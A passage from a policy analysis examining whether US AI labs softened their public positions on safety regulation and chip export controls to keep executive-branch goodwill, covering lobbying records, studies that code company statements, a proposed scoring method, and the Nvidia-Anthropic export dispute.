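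| OpenAI, 2024 | – | Against SB 1047's outside evaluations | Against SB 1047's incident reports | – | – |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Against prior approval | Voluntary only | Against separate state rules | Wanted protection for labs that cooperate | For |
| Microsoft, 2023 | For, including data centers | For, in critical infrastructure | For | For replacing Section 230 | – |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Against prior approval | – | – | – | Warned against state pre-approval |
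| Google, 2022–24 | – | Against SB 1047's evaluations | – | – | – |
| Google, 2025 | Against "regulatory checkpoints" on model development | Voluntary only | Against broad mandates | None for users' misuse | For |
| Meta, 2022–24 | Against | Against SB 1047's risk assessments | – | – | – |
| Meta, 2025 | – | – | – | – | For |
| Anthropic, 2024 | – | Cautiously accepted the amended SB 1047 | Cautiously accepted the amended SB 1047 | – | – |
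| Anthropic, 2025 | – | Wanted federal capacity to test | For | – | Against the moratorium; preferred a federal standard |

xAI is missing because it said so little. Elon Musk supported SB 1047 in August 2024, writing that he had been "an advocate for AI regulation" for over 20 years. The Future of Life Institute found no public position from xAI on either SB 53 or New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in 2025. A lab that goes from supporting a safety bill to saying nothing about the next two looks like an example of the bargain. But xAI had taken few public positions on any legislation, and the Colorado law that it later sued to block has little to do with the dangers that Musk had warned about.

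### Opposition to safety rules before Trump's return

The earliest evidence against the bargain claim comes from the European Union, where several labs lobbied in 2022 and 2023 to weaken the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute. Google DeepMind argued that the law should not treat general-purpose models as "high-risk", a label that would have brought stricter safety obligations. Meta sought exemptions for open-source systems. OpenAI wanted to exempt models such as GPT-4 from strict obligations unless someone adapted them for a specific use.

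OpenAI was asking for lighter rules in Brussels around the time Altman was asking for a licensing agency in Washington. The two requests are compatible if he meant licensing to apply only to future models. But he also told senators that companies like his "bear a lot of responsibility" for their tools, which is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's efforts to delay transparency requirements and limit liability in Europe.

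SB 1047 is a better test because it targeted the most powerful models, which Altman had wanted to regulate. Its requirements included outside evaluations and incident reports. OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, arguing that such requirements would hinder innovation and could drive research abroad. Fifteen months earlier, Altman had included independent audits in his three proposals for national regulation. Google and Meta also opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it.

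Biden was still president and had signed an executive order that placed modest safety requirements on AI developers, so the labs had no obvious reason to think that fighting a safety bill would please his officials. OpenAI's tone in Washington had begun to change. In a March 2024 submission to NTIA on open-weight models, it wrote that "progress relies on innovation and free market competition" (OpenAI, 2024).

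The labs may have been preparing for a possible Trump victory by August 2024, as a defender of the bargain claim could argue, but that can't account for lobbying in 2022. OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until late that year.

Opposition continued in 2025, often through trade groups. Tech:NYC and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, both with ties to Google and Meta, campaigned against the RAISE Act, as did the AI Alliance, which is also linked to Meta. In California, TechNet, which represents Google, opposed SB 53, while the Future of Life Institute found no formal position from Meta or OpenAI. A company's own statements can therefore understate its opposition. If a lab pays a trade group to fight a bill, the lab's own silence is little evidence of whether it is afraid to speak.

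The Illinois bills of 2026 revived OpenAI's earlier request for independent audits, the third of Altman's proposals to Kennedy. But Illinois has no licensing agency and cannot block a model's release for failing a federal test.

### Signing up to European rules

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives companies a recognized way to comply with the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The code commits companies with the most advanced models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. By signing, OpenAI accepted incident reporting in Europe similar to what it had opposed in California a year earlier.

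Signing the code was voluntary, but the labs had to obey the AI Act either way, and the code offered them an easier way to do so. By then they could no longer stop the European law, though they could still hope to stop or override state laws in the United States. A company that mainly wants to limit its costs will fight a rule while it is a proposal and comply once it is law, and most of the labs did so.

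Signing was a strange decision if the labs mainly wanted to stay in the administration's favor. Vance had attacked excessive worry about safety in his Paris speech in February, and Republicans in Congress were citing European regulation as an example to avoid. Altman had told senators in May that OpenAI's European customers had to wait for new products because of the EU's lengthy process. The labs signed anyway, presumably because access to the European market was worth more to them than avoiding any annoyance in Washington. This does not rule out the bargain in general. In the earlier model's terms, either v was unusually high or the labs thought p was low.

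### What the timing implies for the rival explanations

Commercial interest best explains the labs' positions. Google, Meta and OpenAI resisted binding rules in Brussels, Sacramento and Washington, under governments with very different politics. OpenAI and Microsoft's initial requests for licensing are harder to explain this way, though the companies may have wanted a barrier to smaller competitors. Legislation from Congress also seemed possible soon in 2023, and a company that expects a law does better to help write it than to oppose it. By 2025 that prospect had faded, so the companies had less reason to volunteer for regulation.

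The case that the labs sincerely changed their minds is strongest on federal licensing. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and two months later OpenAI told the White House that America's lead over China was "not wide and is narrowing". A lab could reasonably have concluded that slow federal approvals had become more dangerous. But Platformer pointed out that OpenAI and Meta were using DeepSeek to justify policies they already wanted. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 before R1 was released.

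Political agreement explains Meta's position reasonably well, since its enthusiasm for open models predates the second Trump administration. It explains OpenAI's position poorly, because Altman's praise for a light-touch approach in 2025 contradicted his 2023 testimony, when he agreed with Senator Durbin that leaving social media unregulated had turned out badly.

The order of events gives some support to the regulatory capture explanation on preemption of state AI laws. OpenAI and Google formally asked for preemption in March 2025, months before Trump signed his order against those laws. But officials moved first on safety rules in general. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January and Vance gave his speech in February, before the companies made their submissions.

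Given that sequence, the implicit bargain explains less than its proponents usually claim. Labs were already opposing state laws, so the bargain isn't needed to explain that opposition. It could help to explain why, after January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft opposed the kind of federal approval they had once requested, and why even Anthropic presented safety testing as a matter of national security. Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium is evidence against any version of the bargain in which every lab that needs federal approvals falls silent. Testing the bargain in OpenAI's case would require evidence, now missing, about whether anyone there still wanted a licensing agency in 2025 and decided not to say so.

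## Studies that code company positions, and what they can measure

Anyone who compares company statements has to choose which passages to use, and another reader might choose differently. Coding can reduce this problem. Researchers define categories or a scale in advance, and then people or a language model apply them to every document. Several teams have coded AI companies' policy statements, or their influence on government, but mostly to study something other than whether a lab softened its position once it depended on officials.

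### Ten thousand comments on the AI Action Plan

*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) sorted all 10,068 published responses to the White House's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan. The researchers used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to identify each comment's sender and assign up to two of six "worldviews": accelerationist, responsible AI advocate, open AI innovator, safety advocate, public interest AI and national security hawk. The model discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague. That left 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from everyone else. The researchers also read 45 submissions closely.

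OpenAI, Meta and Amazon were coded as accelerationists, who want fast development and few rules. Microsoft and IBM were closer to "responsible AI", which for them mostly meant voluntary standards and documentation. Anthropic was the most vocal safety advocate.

Before the full run, the researchers compared Gemini's answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The two models agreed on about 99% of institution types and 85% of worldviews. Agreement doesn't establish accuracy, because two models can make the same mistake. It also reveals little about how the models classified the labs, because the 16 large companies sent fewer than 0.2% of the remaining comments. The models could have disagreed about all 16 without visibly changing the 85%. If they disagreed about companies at the average rate, they would have classified two or three of the 16 differently.

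The instructions to the model are a bigger problem for anyone testing the bargain claim. The researchers let the model use file names, which could contain the sender's name, so the coding wasn't blind. A model trained on years of news about Anthropic may be biased toward labeling it a safety advocate. They also told the model to label anyone whose comment stressed American leadership in international competition a national security hawk. Such a comment could not count as "responsible AI", even if it mentioned accountability, unless it clearly focused on fairness or ethics. A company could therefore change its label by making the same request in the administration's preferred terms. The model labeled Anthropic both a national security hawk and a safety advocate, though Anthropic had also asked for strict export controls, which would justify the hawk label anyway.

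The six worldviews are unordered categories, so they can't measure how far a company has moved. Meta, for example, counts as an accelerationist, an open AI innovator and a national security hawk. The study also can't show any shift, because all the comments date from a few weeks in early 2025.

### Citations, interviews and news stories

For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues gathered 13,698 comments from 40 federal dockets on AI (proposed rules and requests for information). After removing short comments, duplicates and unreadable files, they coded the evidence cited in 2,664 comments. At equal length, university comments contained 2.4 times as many citations as business comments, and those from civil society groups 2.3 times as many. This fits poorly with the theory that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information, at least in public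 comments. But the researchers did not record what each commenter wanted the government to do, so their data can't show whether a lab favored strict or lenient rules.

Their methods are more useful here than their results. They checked their language model against 101 comments they had annotated by hand, and it found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on the format. Their statistical model accounted for differences between dockets, since agencies ask different questions, and between organizations, since many comment repeatedly. A study of shifting positions would need to check its coding by hand and account for the same differences.

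Most information about industry influence isn't public, so Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of 17 interviews as a way companies influence US policy, advocacy in 13 and influence over academic research in 10. These counts don't measure how much each channel affects policy. The team didn't approach anyone then working at a developer of general-purpose AI. Most of the experts did not think companies had captured US policy by that point.

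Birhane and colleagues counted signs of capture in 100 news articles, 25 from a pool they had collected themselves and 75 from Reuters. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set and 3% of the second, so the results depend heavily on who picks the articles. Two people coded each article separately and then agreed on a final answer. In the separate coding, they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Exact agreement is hard to reach with 27 mechanisms to choose from, but no overlap on a third of the articles is poor.

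The Reuters articles allow a rough comparison over time. Those from late 2023 to mid-2024 contained about two mechanisms each on average, and those from January to March 2025 contained about three. Companies may have pressed officials harder once Trump took office, but journalists may also have written more about it, and the later period has only 33 articles.

Both Wei's and Birhane's categories cover companies' influence on government. Birhane and colleagues have a category for governments that adopt the industry's framing, for example, but none for companies that adopt the government's. If a lab dropped a safety proposal because it feared losing a license, these researchers would either miss it or count it as capture.

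### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute comes closest to scoring the same labs repeatedly. Its *Indicator Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025) described seven companies' positions on the EU's AI Act, state bills and preemption, but did not score them. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) updated this record and graded nine companies on safety as a whole. This was the fourth edition of the index, and 35 of its 37 indicators carried over from the third. Between those two editions, OpenAI fell from C+ to C and xAI from D to F, while Anthropic stayed at C+.

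These grades don't measure changes in policy positions, because lobbying on safety laws is only one of ten indicators in the information sharing category. Each outside expert decides how much each indicator counts and gives a company a single grade for the category. OpenAI's B− therefore also reflects how openly it documents its models and reports incidents. The panel also gained a member between editions.

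The entries behind the grades are more informative. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, took "no public stance" on SB 53 in 2025, and endorsed Illinois's SB 315 in 2026. Coded as −1, 0 and +1, these positions look like growing support for regulation in the years when the bargain claim predicts the opposite. Endorsing a state law also went against the administration's campaign to stop such laws. But the three bills had different requirements, so a company whose views never changed could have opposed one and supported another.

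Even the zero is debatable, because the Future of Life Institute lists OpenAI's August 2025 letter to California's governor under preemption, and another coder could reasonably read it as opposition to SB 53.

### How to measure a shift

A proper measurement needs a scale that the researchers fix before they read the documents. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, show how to make one. They turned the eight commitments that companies gave the White House in 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording, and applied them to 16 companies. OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%. The questions concern what companies did, not which laws they wanted, but anyone could ask them again a year later and compare the answers. A similar scale for policy positions might look like this:

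| Score | Strictest federal measure the company supports for frontier models |
|---|---|
| 4 | Government approval before release |
| 3 | Mandatory testing or outside audits, without government approval |
| 2 | Mandatory publication of safety information |
| 1 | Voluntary measures only |
| 0 | None |

The ranking involves judgment, since a tough audit could burden a company more than an easy license. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) argues that every scoring system involves such judgments, and that researchers should make them visible so that others can dispute them.

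Researchers should also score the same type of document each year. Testimony from one year and a written submission from the next are hard to compare, because a witness answers whatever senators ask, while a company's policy staff can spend weeks on a submission. Companies' responses to federal requests for comment are the best source, although agencies don't issue comparable requests every year.

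The coders shouldn't know which company wrote a document or when. Someone has to remove names, dates and products first, and even then Meta's enthusiasm for open models might reveal the author. Researchers can test the blinding by asking the coders to guess the author, and if they are usually right, it has failed. A language model used as a coder may recognize a published text from its training data, so removing the names may not be enough. Researchers who use a language model should also keep the same model and prompt for every year, because the outputs of commercial models vary with both.

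The hardest part is finding a comparison company that depends less on officials but is otherwise similar. Since June 2026 every American frontier lab has needed some goodwill to release its best models. The French company Mistral depends less on Washington, but it is much smaller and has a different home government. Researchers could instead compare what the same lab tells Washington and another government. If the lab softens its position only in Washington, a sincere change of mind probably isn't the reason. But American officials can read foreign submissions too, so a cautious lab might soften its position in both places.

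### A worked comparison

Suppose two coders use this scale to score an exposed lab and a less exposed one, before and after the exposed lab starts to need a valuable license. The numbers are invented.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed lab | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Comparison lab | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Difference | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The exposed lab used to support mandatory testing and now supports only voluntary measures. The comparison lab's 2.5 is the average of one coder's 3 and the other's 2. Its half-point fall is an estimate of how far the exposed lab's score would have fallen anyway, for example because Chinese competition worried both companies. Subtracting it from the exposed lab's two-point fall leaves −1.5 as the estimated effect of exposure.

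This assumes that the two labs would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Scores from earlier years can help check the assumption. Suppose that in the previous year, before it needed the license, the exposed lab had dropped from 4 to 3 while the comparison lab stayed at 3. If that trend had continued, it would account for 1 of the 1.5 points. OpenAI was already fighting SB 1047 in 2024, so in a study that started in January 2025, an older trend could easily look like an effect of the new administration.

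The comparison also can't separate the effect of exposure from the effect of anything else that changed for only one of the labs. If the exposed lab also launched a product that mandatory testing would delay, its score would fall for commercial reasons.

### Why five companies are too few

The gap could also be due to chance, since companies revise their positions for many reasons and one of them has to change the most. A permutation test is a standard way to check this with few cases. If exposure makes no difference, the label "exposed" could belong to any of the companies. Researchers therefore treat each company in turn as the exposed one and recalculate the gap. The p-value is the share of these gaps that are at least as large as the real one.

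Suppose there are five labs, and only lab A is really exposed.

| Lab treated as exposed | Its change | Average change of the other four | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| B | −1 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.875 | +0.375 |
| D | −0.5 | −0.875 | +0.375 |
| E | 0 | −1 | +1 |

Lab A has the most negative gap, which is the best possible result for the bargain claim. But A is one of only five possible choices, and the real choice always counts as one of the five, so the p-value is 1/5, or 0.2, the lowest it can be. Researchers usually want 0.05 or less. Even if A had fallen from 4 to 0 and the others had not changed, the p-value would still be 0.2. More documents and coders would make each score more reliable, but they would not lower the minimum p-value, which depends on the number of companies.

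Having more exposed companies would lower the smallest possible p-value somewhat. With two exposed labs among five, there are ten possible pairs, so the p-value could be as low as 0.1. With three among six, it could be as low as 0.05.

Researchers could also rank the labs by how exposed they are. Five labs can be ranked in 120 ways, so a perfect match between exposure and softening would have a p-value of about 0.008. Researchers would have to settle the ranking before seeing any scores, and the ranking would be hard to defend. For example, OpenAI has the larger project in the Gulf, while xAI's still needs licenses, and it isn't obvious which lab is more exposed to the Commerce Department.

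### What the documents leave out

Commerce in 2023 and the White House in 2025 framed their requests so differently that a lab whose views hadn't changed would probably have scored lower in 2025. A comparison company helps because it answered the same questions. If the exposed lab adapts its answers to the questioner more than the comparison company does, that is close to what the bargain claim predicts. But coders should score using the administration's vocabulary separately from dropping a policy request, which is a much larger concession.

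Trade groups create another distortion, and researchers treat them differently. The Future of Life Institute lists trade groups' positions under their member companies. Carvão and colleagues put the groups in civil society, along with universities and individual citizens, while Tran and colleagues give them their own category. On Illinois's SB 315, the Future of Life Institute records no position from Google or Meta themselves, only opposition from a trade group to which both belong. A study would therefore code both companies as opponents if it counted the group's position as theirs, and as silent if it ignored trade groups.

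Tran and colleagues found that trade groups cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, which suggests that companies leave some of the formal argument to trade groups. A lab that moved its opposition to a trade group would appear to have softened its position when it had not. Researchers should score trade groups separately and report the results with and without them.

Private lobbying often leaves no document to code. A lab might take a milder position in public than in private, or privately ask officials to drop a rule that it praises in public. Some of OpenAI's lobbying on the EU's AI Act is on record because *Time* reported on it, but any similar requests that went unreported would be missing from the data. These gaps can lead researchers to miss a bargain or to infer one that doesn't exist.

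Silence is the worst problem for this purpose, because a company may keep its side of an implicit bargain by no longer mentioning a subject. Whether a study detects this depends on how it scores silence. Suppose a lab supports mandatory testing and mandatory publication one year, and coders give it 3 on each. The next year it repeats its support for publication but doesn't mention testing. The lab's average stays at 3 if the coders skip the missing topic, but drops to 1.5 if they score it as zero.

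Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no adequate public evidence. Eleven of their 16 companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, but a company may protect its weights well and choose not to describe how. For policy positions, it would be better to give dropped topics a separate code, used only where the company took a position before and the new request invited it to do so again. Researchers could then report the result twice, once excluding the dropped topics and once scoring them as zero. This would detect a lab that stopped asking for mandatory tests, but not one whose staff drafted a call for them and cut it before anyone outside saw it.

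## Comparing companies on chip export policy

Comparing companies on chip exports is more informative than comparing them on safety rules because their interests in exports conflict. Lighter safety rules would save every frontier lab money, but a chip sale to China that makes money for Nvidia may help a Chinese developer take customers from an American lab. If profit alone decided what companies said, chip sellers would praise exports to China and labs would criticize them, whatever the administration wanted. Fear of the officials they all face is one possible reason for a company to depart from that pattern.

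### What each company stands to gain

Nvidia and AMD want as many permitted buyers as possible. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, but it made $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

Anthropic and OpenAI buy or rent computing power and compete with Chinese labs such as DeepSeek. Export controls on China slow those competitors and may leave more chips for American buyers. OpenAI also wants exports to friendly countries to continue, because it needs chips in Abu Dhabi.

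Microsoft, Amazon and Google need chips at home and permission to install them in data centers abroad. They gain from rules that are strict on China and lenient on American cloud companies. Google and Amazon also design chips, so they depend less on Nvidia. Meta buys chips in huge numbers, mostly for its own use, and would gain from any rule that put American buyers first.

In March 2025 the companies' views of the Diffusion Rule, Biden's worldwide licensing system, matched these interests fairly well. Meyer compared their requests to the White House. OpenAI and Microsoft wanted more countries in the top tier, which had no caps on chip imports. Microsoft also wanted Commerce to enforce the requirement that the best chips go only to certified data centers, because small providers in Asia and the Middle East were renting out chips without asking who their customers were. Google disliked the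 whole rule and complained of "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies. Anthropic wanted tighter limits on middle-tier countries and controls on the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with existing limits.

Nvidia attacked the rule in January 2025, when Biden had a week left in office, so the officials it was criticizing had almost no time to retaliate.

### Anthropic's quarrel with Nvidia

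On April 30, 2025, Anthropic published a post defending the Diffusion Rule and asking for a lower limit on what middle-tier buyers could import without a license. To show that smuggling was a problem, it cited cases of smugglers hiding chips in fake baby bumps and packing them alongside live lobsters. Nvidia replied that American firms should focus on innovation instead of telling "tall tales" about smuggling heavy, delicate electronics that way.

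Two weeks later Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule, so Anthropic lost that argument. But Anthropic's call for controls on sales to China matched the administration's policy that spring. In April officials had begun to require a license for the H20, a requirement that Nvidia expected to cost it up to $5.5 billion. Anthropic's position on China conflicted with the administration's only in July, when the administration decided to let H20 sales resume.

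Nvidia has since partly changed its position on smuggling. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that he now believed smugglers were diverting computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026).

### Selling licenses for a share of revenue

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips in China, in return for export licenses. Trump said he first asked for 20% and that Huang talked him down.

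In December 2025 Trump extended the idea to the more powerful H200. Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Trump called the payment a tariff, which has some legal importance because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows them on imports. The January 2026 rule that set up case-by-case review of the H200 also covered AMD's MI325X.

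Nvidia's permission to export H200 chips has a stated price, which an implicit bargain lacks. Nvidia would owe the US government $250 million on every $1 billion of H200 sales, so if it sells on those terms, the permission must be worth at least that much to it. Each side can also check whether the other has kept its part of the deal, which officials can't easily do when a lab's part is to stay silent.

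The revenue shares make the bargain claim more plausible in one respect. Export controls exist to protect national security, but by taking a cut of chip sales, the administration has shown companies that it will negotiate over the controls. A lab could reasonably conclude that the administration might also accept things other than money. However, officials who can openly ask for money have less reason to accept a lab's silence instead.

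Paying the 25% also didn't remove Nvidia's need for goodwill, because Commerce still reviews each application and can refuse a company that has agreed to pay. At the December hearing, Senator Chris Van Hollen asked Huang about two less formal payments, a fundraising dinner at Mar-a-Lago that reportedly cost $1 million a plate and Nvidia's $25 million donation to Trump's ballroom project. *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026) transcribes the questioning. A donation falls between the two kinds of exchange because it has a known amount but no stated return.

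Labs don't export chips, so they have no chip revenue to share. Anything officials want from a lab has to take another form, such as cooperation on testing, investment or restraint in public. The Nvidia deals are therefore an imperfect guide to how officials treat labs.

The licenses have turned out to be worth less than the argument over them suggests. Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that documents show the administration approved huge chip sales to Chinese companies. But Nvidia has stopped selling the H200 under license, according to Faisal, so the government's 25% share of those sales now brings in nothing.

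### The administration's case for exports

Officials have a serious argument for selling chips abroad. Developers who write software for Nvidia's chips find it costly to switch, so each sale helps keep them on American technology. If the US refuses a sale, Huawei may win it, spend the revenue on better chips, and later sell those to other countries. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

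Huang makes nearly the same argument. In early December 2026 he warned that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). The first principle in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), is that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology.

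The argument is strongest for countries that could realistically choose either supplier. It is weaker for China, where the government wants domestic chips to replace American ones and any dependence may be temporary. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that a Commerce Department analysis in the spring of 2026 found DeepSeek's V4 Pro only about eight months behind the American frontier. Supporters of exports can cite this as a sign that controls have failed, while opponents can reply that the lead is too small for the United States to risk selling China more computing power.

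Conservatives also disagree about chip export policy. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, accuse Washington of "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes" that China can exploit. The administration has also damaged its own case for promoting American AI abroad. After Commerce put export controls on an Anthropic model in June 2026, Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, told Axios that the strategy behind the promotion program was evidently "no longer relevant to decision makers". Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* also quotes an unnamed industry source who expected foreign customers to find it harder to commit to buying American AI.

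Officials who sincerely hold this view need no silence from Nvidia in return for licenses, and its public arguments even help them.

### The bills in Congress

The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have required chipmakers to meet American demand before selling advanced chips to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Nvidia publicly criticized the bill as bad for competition, according to Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much*. Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic supported it. investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia’s China chip exports* (2025) explains that they favored a clause letting "trusted entities" export chips without a government license. The clause would have made cloud companies with data centers abroad less dependent on discretionary government approval.

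Microsoft openly backed the GAIN AI Act, while officials at Amazon's cloud unit privately told Senate staff that they supported it. Google, Meta and Trump took no position, according to Ammon News' *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China*. David Sacks and other White House officials told the sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, that the bill would have little effect because the Commerce Department already regulates chip exports. Some opposition came from outside the chip industry. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argues that energy, engineers and innovation would do more for the American lead than the bill would.

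Lawmakers left the bill out of that year's defense package after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing. In 2026 they tried again with other measures.

| Bill | What it would do | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; restrict remote access; give Congress 30 days to block other advanced-chip licenses | Leaders agreed to put it in the defense bill |
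| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips | Leaders agreed to put it in the defense bill |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment; give allies 150 days to adopt matching controls | Leaders agreed to put it in the defense bill |
| Stop Stealing our Chips Act | Reward whistleblowers who report illegal exports | Passed the Senate in May |

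Blackwell is the generation after the H200. The whistleblower bill passed unanimously, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026).

The Chip Security Act met little open resistance from companies. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March, according to *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee*, from the office of Representative Bill Huizenga. Chip designers, cloud companies and AI safety groups all lobbied on it, along with 31 lobbying firms by Legis1's count, though the count doesn't show which side they were on. The amendment Huizenga (2026) offered to the House defense bill in June would start by assessing possible tracking methods and incentives to adopt them, which a chipmaker could accept more easily than an immediate requirement.

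In July, Senate leaders prepared to add the three main bills to the defense package, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that by September the two companies were asking the administration to help remove or soften the provisions. So executive goodwill can help a chip company even when Congress makes the decision.

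Nvidia's own troubles then changed the politics. Huang resigned on November 12 over extramarital affairs, one of them with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia chips. Some accuse the former executive of ties to Chinese intelligence, and Huang says he didn't believe she was a spy. Nvidia reinstated him eleven days later under pressure from Trump, according to Reuters' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China’s chip access* (2026). Huang disclosed at the hearing that Trump had called him twice during his absence and that Vice President Vance had offered Nvidia's board assurances from administration officials (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, in *Jensen Huang hearing*).

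Helping a chief executive get his job back didn't protect Nvidia's business, even though it was a larger personal favor than any license in this record. That same month, Commerce extended its chip controls to more countries and restricted seven Asian firms, and lawmakers from both parties became more determined to pass the bills. Senate Banking chair Tim Scott endorsed them on December 3, the day of the hearing. According to Faisal, he was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed.

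The bills could still fail. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, put the chance of at least a couple passing at up to 65%. He expected a trade in which Trump gets Huang back at Nvidia and Congress gets more control over chips. Darrell West of Brookings thought Trump would have to sign the defense bill with almost anything in it because he wants the military spending. Both spoke to Marketplace for *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

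Nvidia was adjusting its position by then. Huang testified that America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country, which is close to the idea behind the GAIN AI Act. Banks reminded him that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose that bill, and asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang said he didn't recall the comment. Three days earlier, Nvidia had announced that it would require some cloud customers abroad to use software that can track its chips for government audits.

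This is the clearest case of a company softening its statements in the chip dispute, and the pressure came from Congress. Senators were discussing subpoenas for Nvidia's board while the president was defending Huang. Companies do change what they say when officials can hurt them, but the bargain claim is about officials in the executive branch.

If the AI Overwatch Act passes, the executive branch will lose some of its leverage. For 18 months, Commerce will not be able to offer any company a license to sell Blackwell chips to China, and Congress will be able to object to the licenses Commerce still issues.

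### Where commercial interest falls short

The table collects the positions from 2025 and 2026. A dash means the company took no prominent public position.

| Company | Diffusion Rule, early 2025 | Chip sales to China | Bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Against | For | Against GAIN in 2025; lobbied to weaken the 2026 bills |
| AMD | Less outspoken than Nvidia | For; accepted the 15% share | Lobbied to weaken the 2026 bills |
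| Anthropic | For, with tighter limits | Against, in both years | For GAIN |
| OpenAI | Wanted more countries in the top tier | Doubted in August 2025 that controls work | Not among GAIN's reported backers |
| Microsoft | Wanted more countries in the top tier and better enforcement | – | For GAIN, publicly |
| Amazon | – | – | For GAIN, privately |
| Google | Against | – | No position on GAIN |
| Meta | – | – | No position on GAIN |

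Commercial interest predicts most of the companies' positions on chip exports. It explains the chip sellers' positions almost completely, and it explains why Microsoft wanted both wider access to foreign markets and priority over Chinese buyers. It doesn't explain why Anthropic and OpenAI, which face the same Chinese competitors, have behaved so differently.

Anthropic has kept criticizing chip sales to China, even at awkward moments. In January 2026 Dario Amodei compared them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. On May 14, while Trump was in China for a summit, Anthropic published a post calling for stricter export controls and better defenses against Chinese theft of American technology. The same week, OpenAI's Chris Lehane proposed a global system for governing AI that could include China, according to Axios. In early December Amodei was still arguing that the United States should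 not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them.

In 2025, OpenAI warned the White House that the American lead was narrowing and asked for a ban on Huawei chips, but it did not campaign against selling Nvidia's chips to China. OpenAI may have been keeping quiet about a policy that hurts it, or Sam Altman may simply believe that export controls don't work. He said in August 2025 that this was his instinct, because China would find ways around them.

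Free riding could also explain OpenAI's restraint. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ban on chip sales to China is worth $500 million to each American lab, and that one lab's public support raises the chance of a ban by one percentage point. That lab then gains an expected $5 million by speaking up. In the earlier model, the government's favor had a future value of $950million, so even a 1% chance of losing it is an expected loss of $9.5 million. A lab that counts only its own profits stays quiet and hopes that Anthropic will make the case. This is a version of the implicit bargain, but it requires so little fear that nobody at the lab would need to feel threatened.

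By the same reasoning, profit alone doesn't easily explain Anthropic's outspoken support for export controls. Its reputation for caution may help it attract recruits and customers. More likely, its leaders also care about outcomes that don't affect its finances, such as what the Chinese military could do with advanced AI. Controls would help Anthropic, as critics who call its position self-serving point out, but they would help OpenAI about as much.

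Some of the silence may have more to do with Nvidia than with Washington. When chips are scarce, Nvidia can choose which customers to supply first. Amazon's private support for GAIN and Meta's silence would make sense if the companies didn't want to annoy their main supplier. Trump hadn't taken a position on the bill, so they had less reason to worry about him. But dependence on Nvidia doesn't always produce silence. Nvidia said in November 2025 that it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic continued to oppose Nvidia's sales to China.

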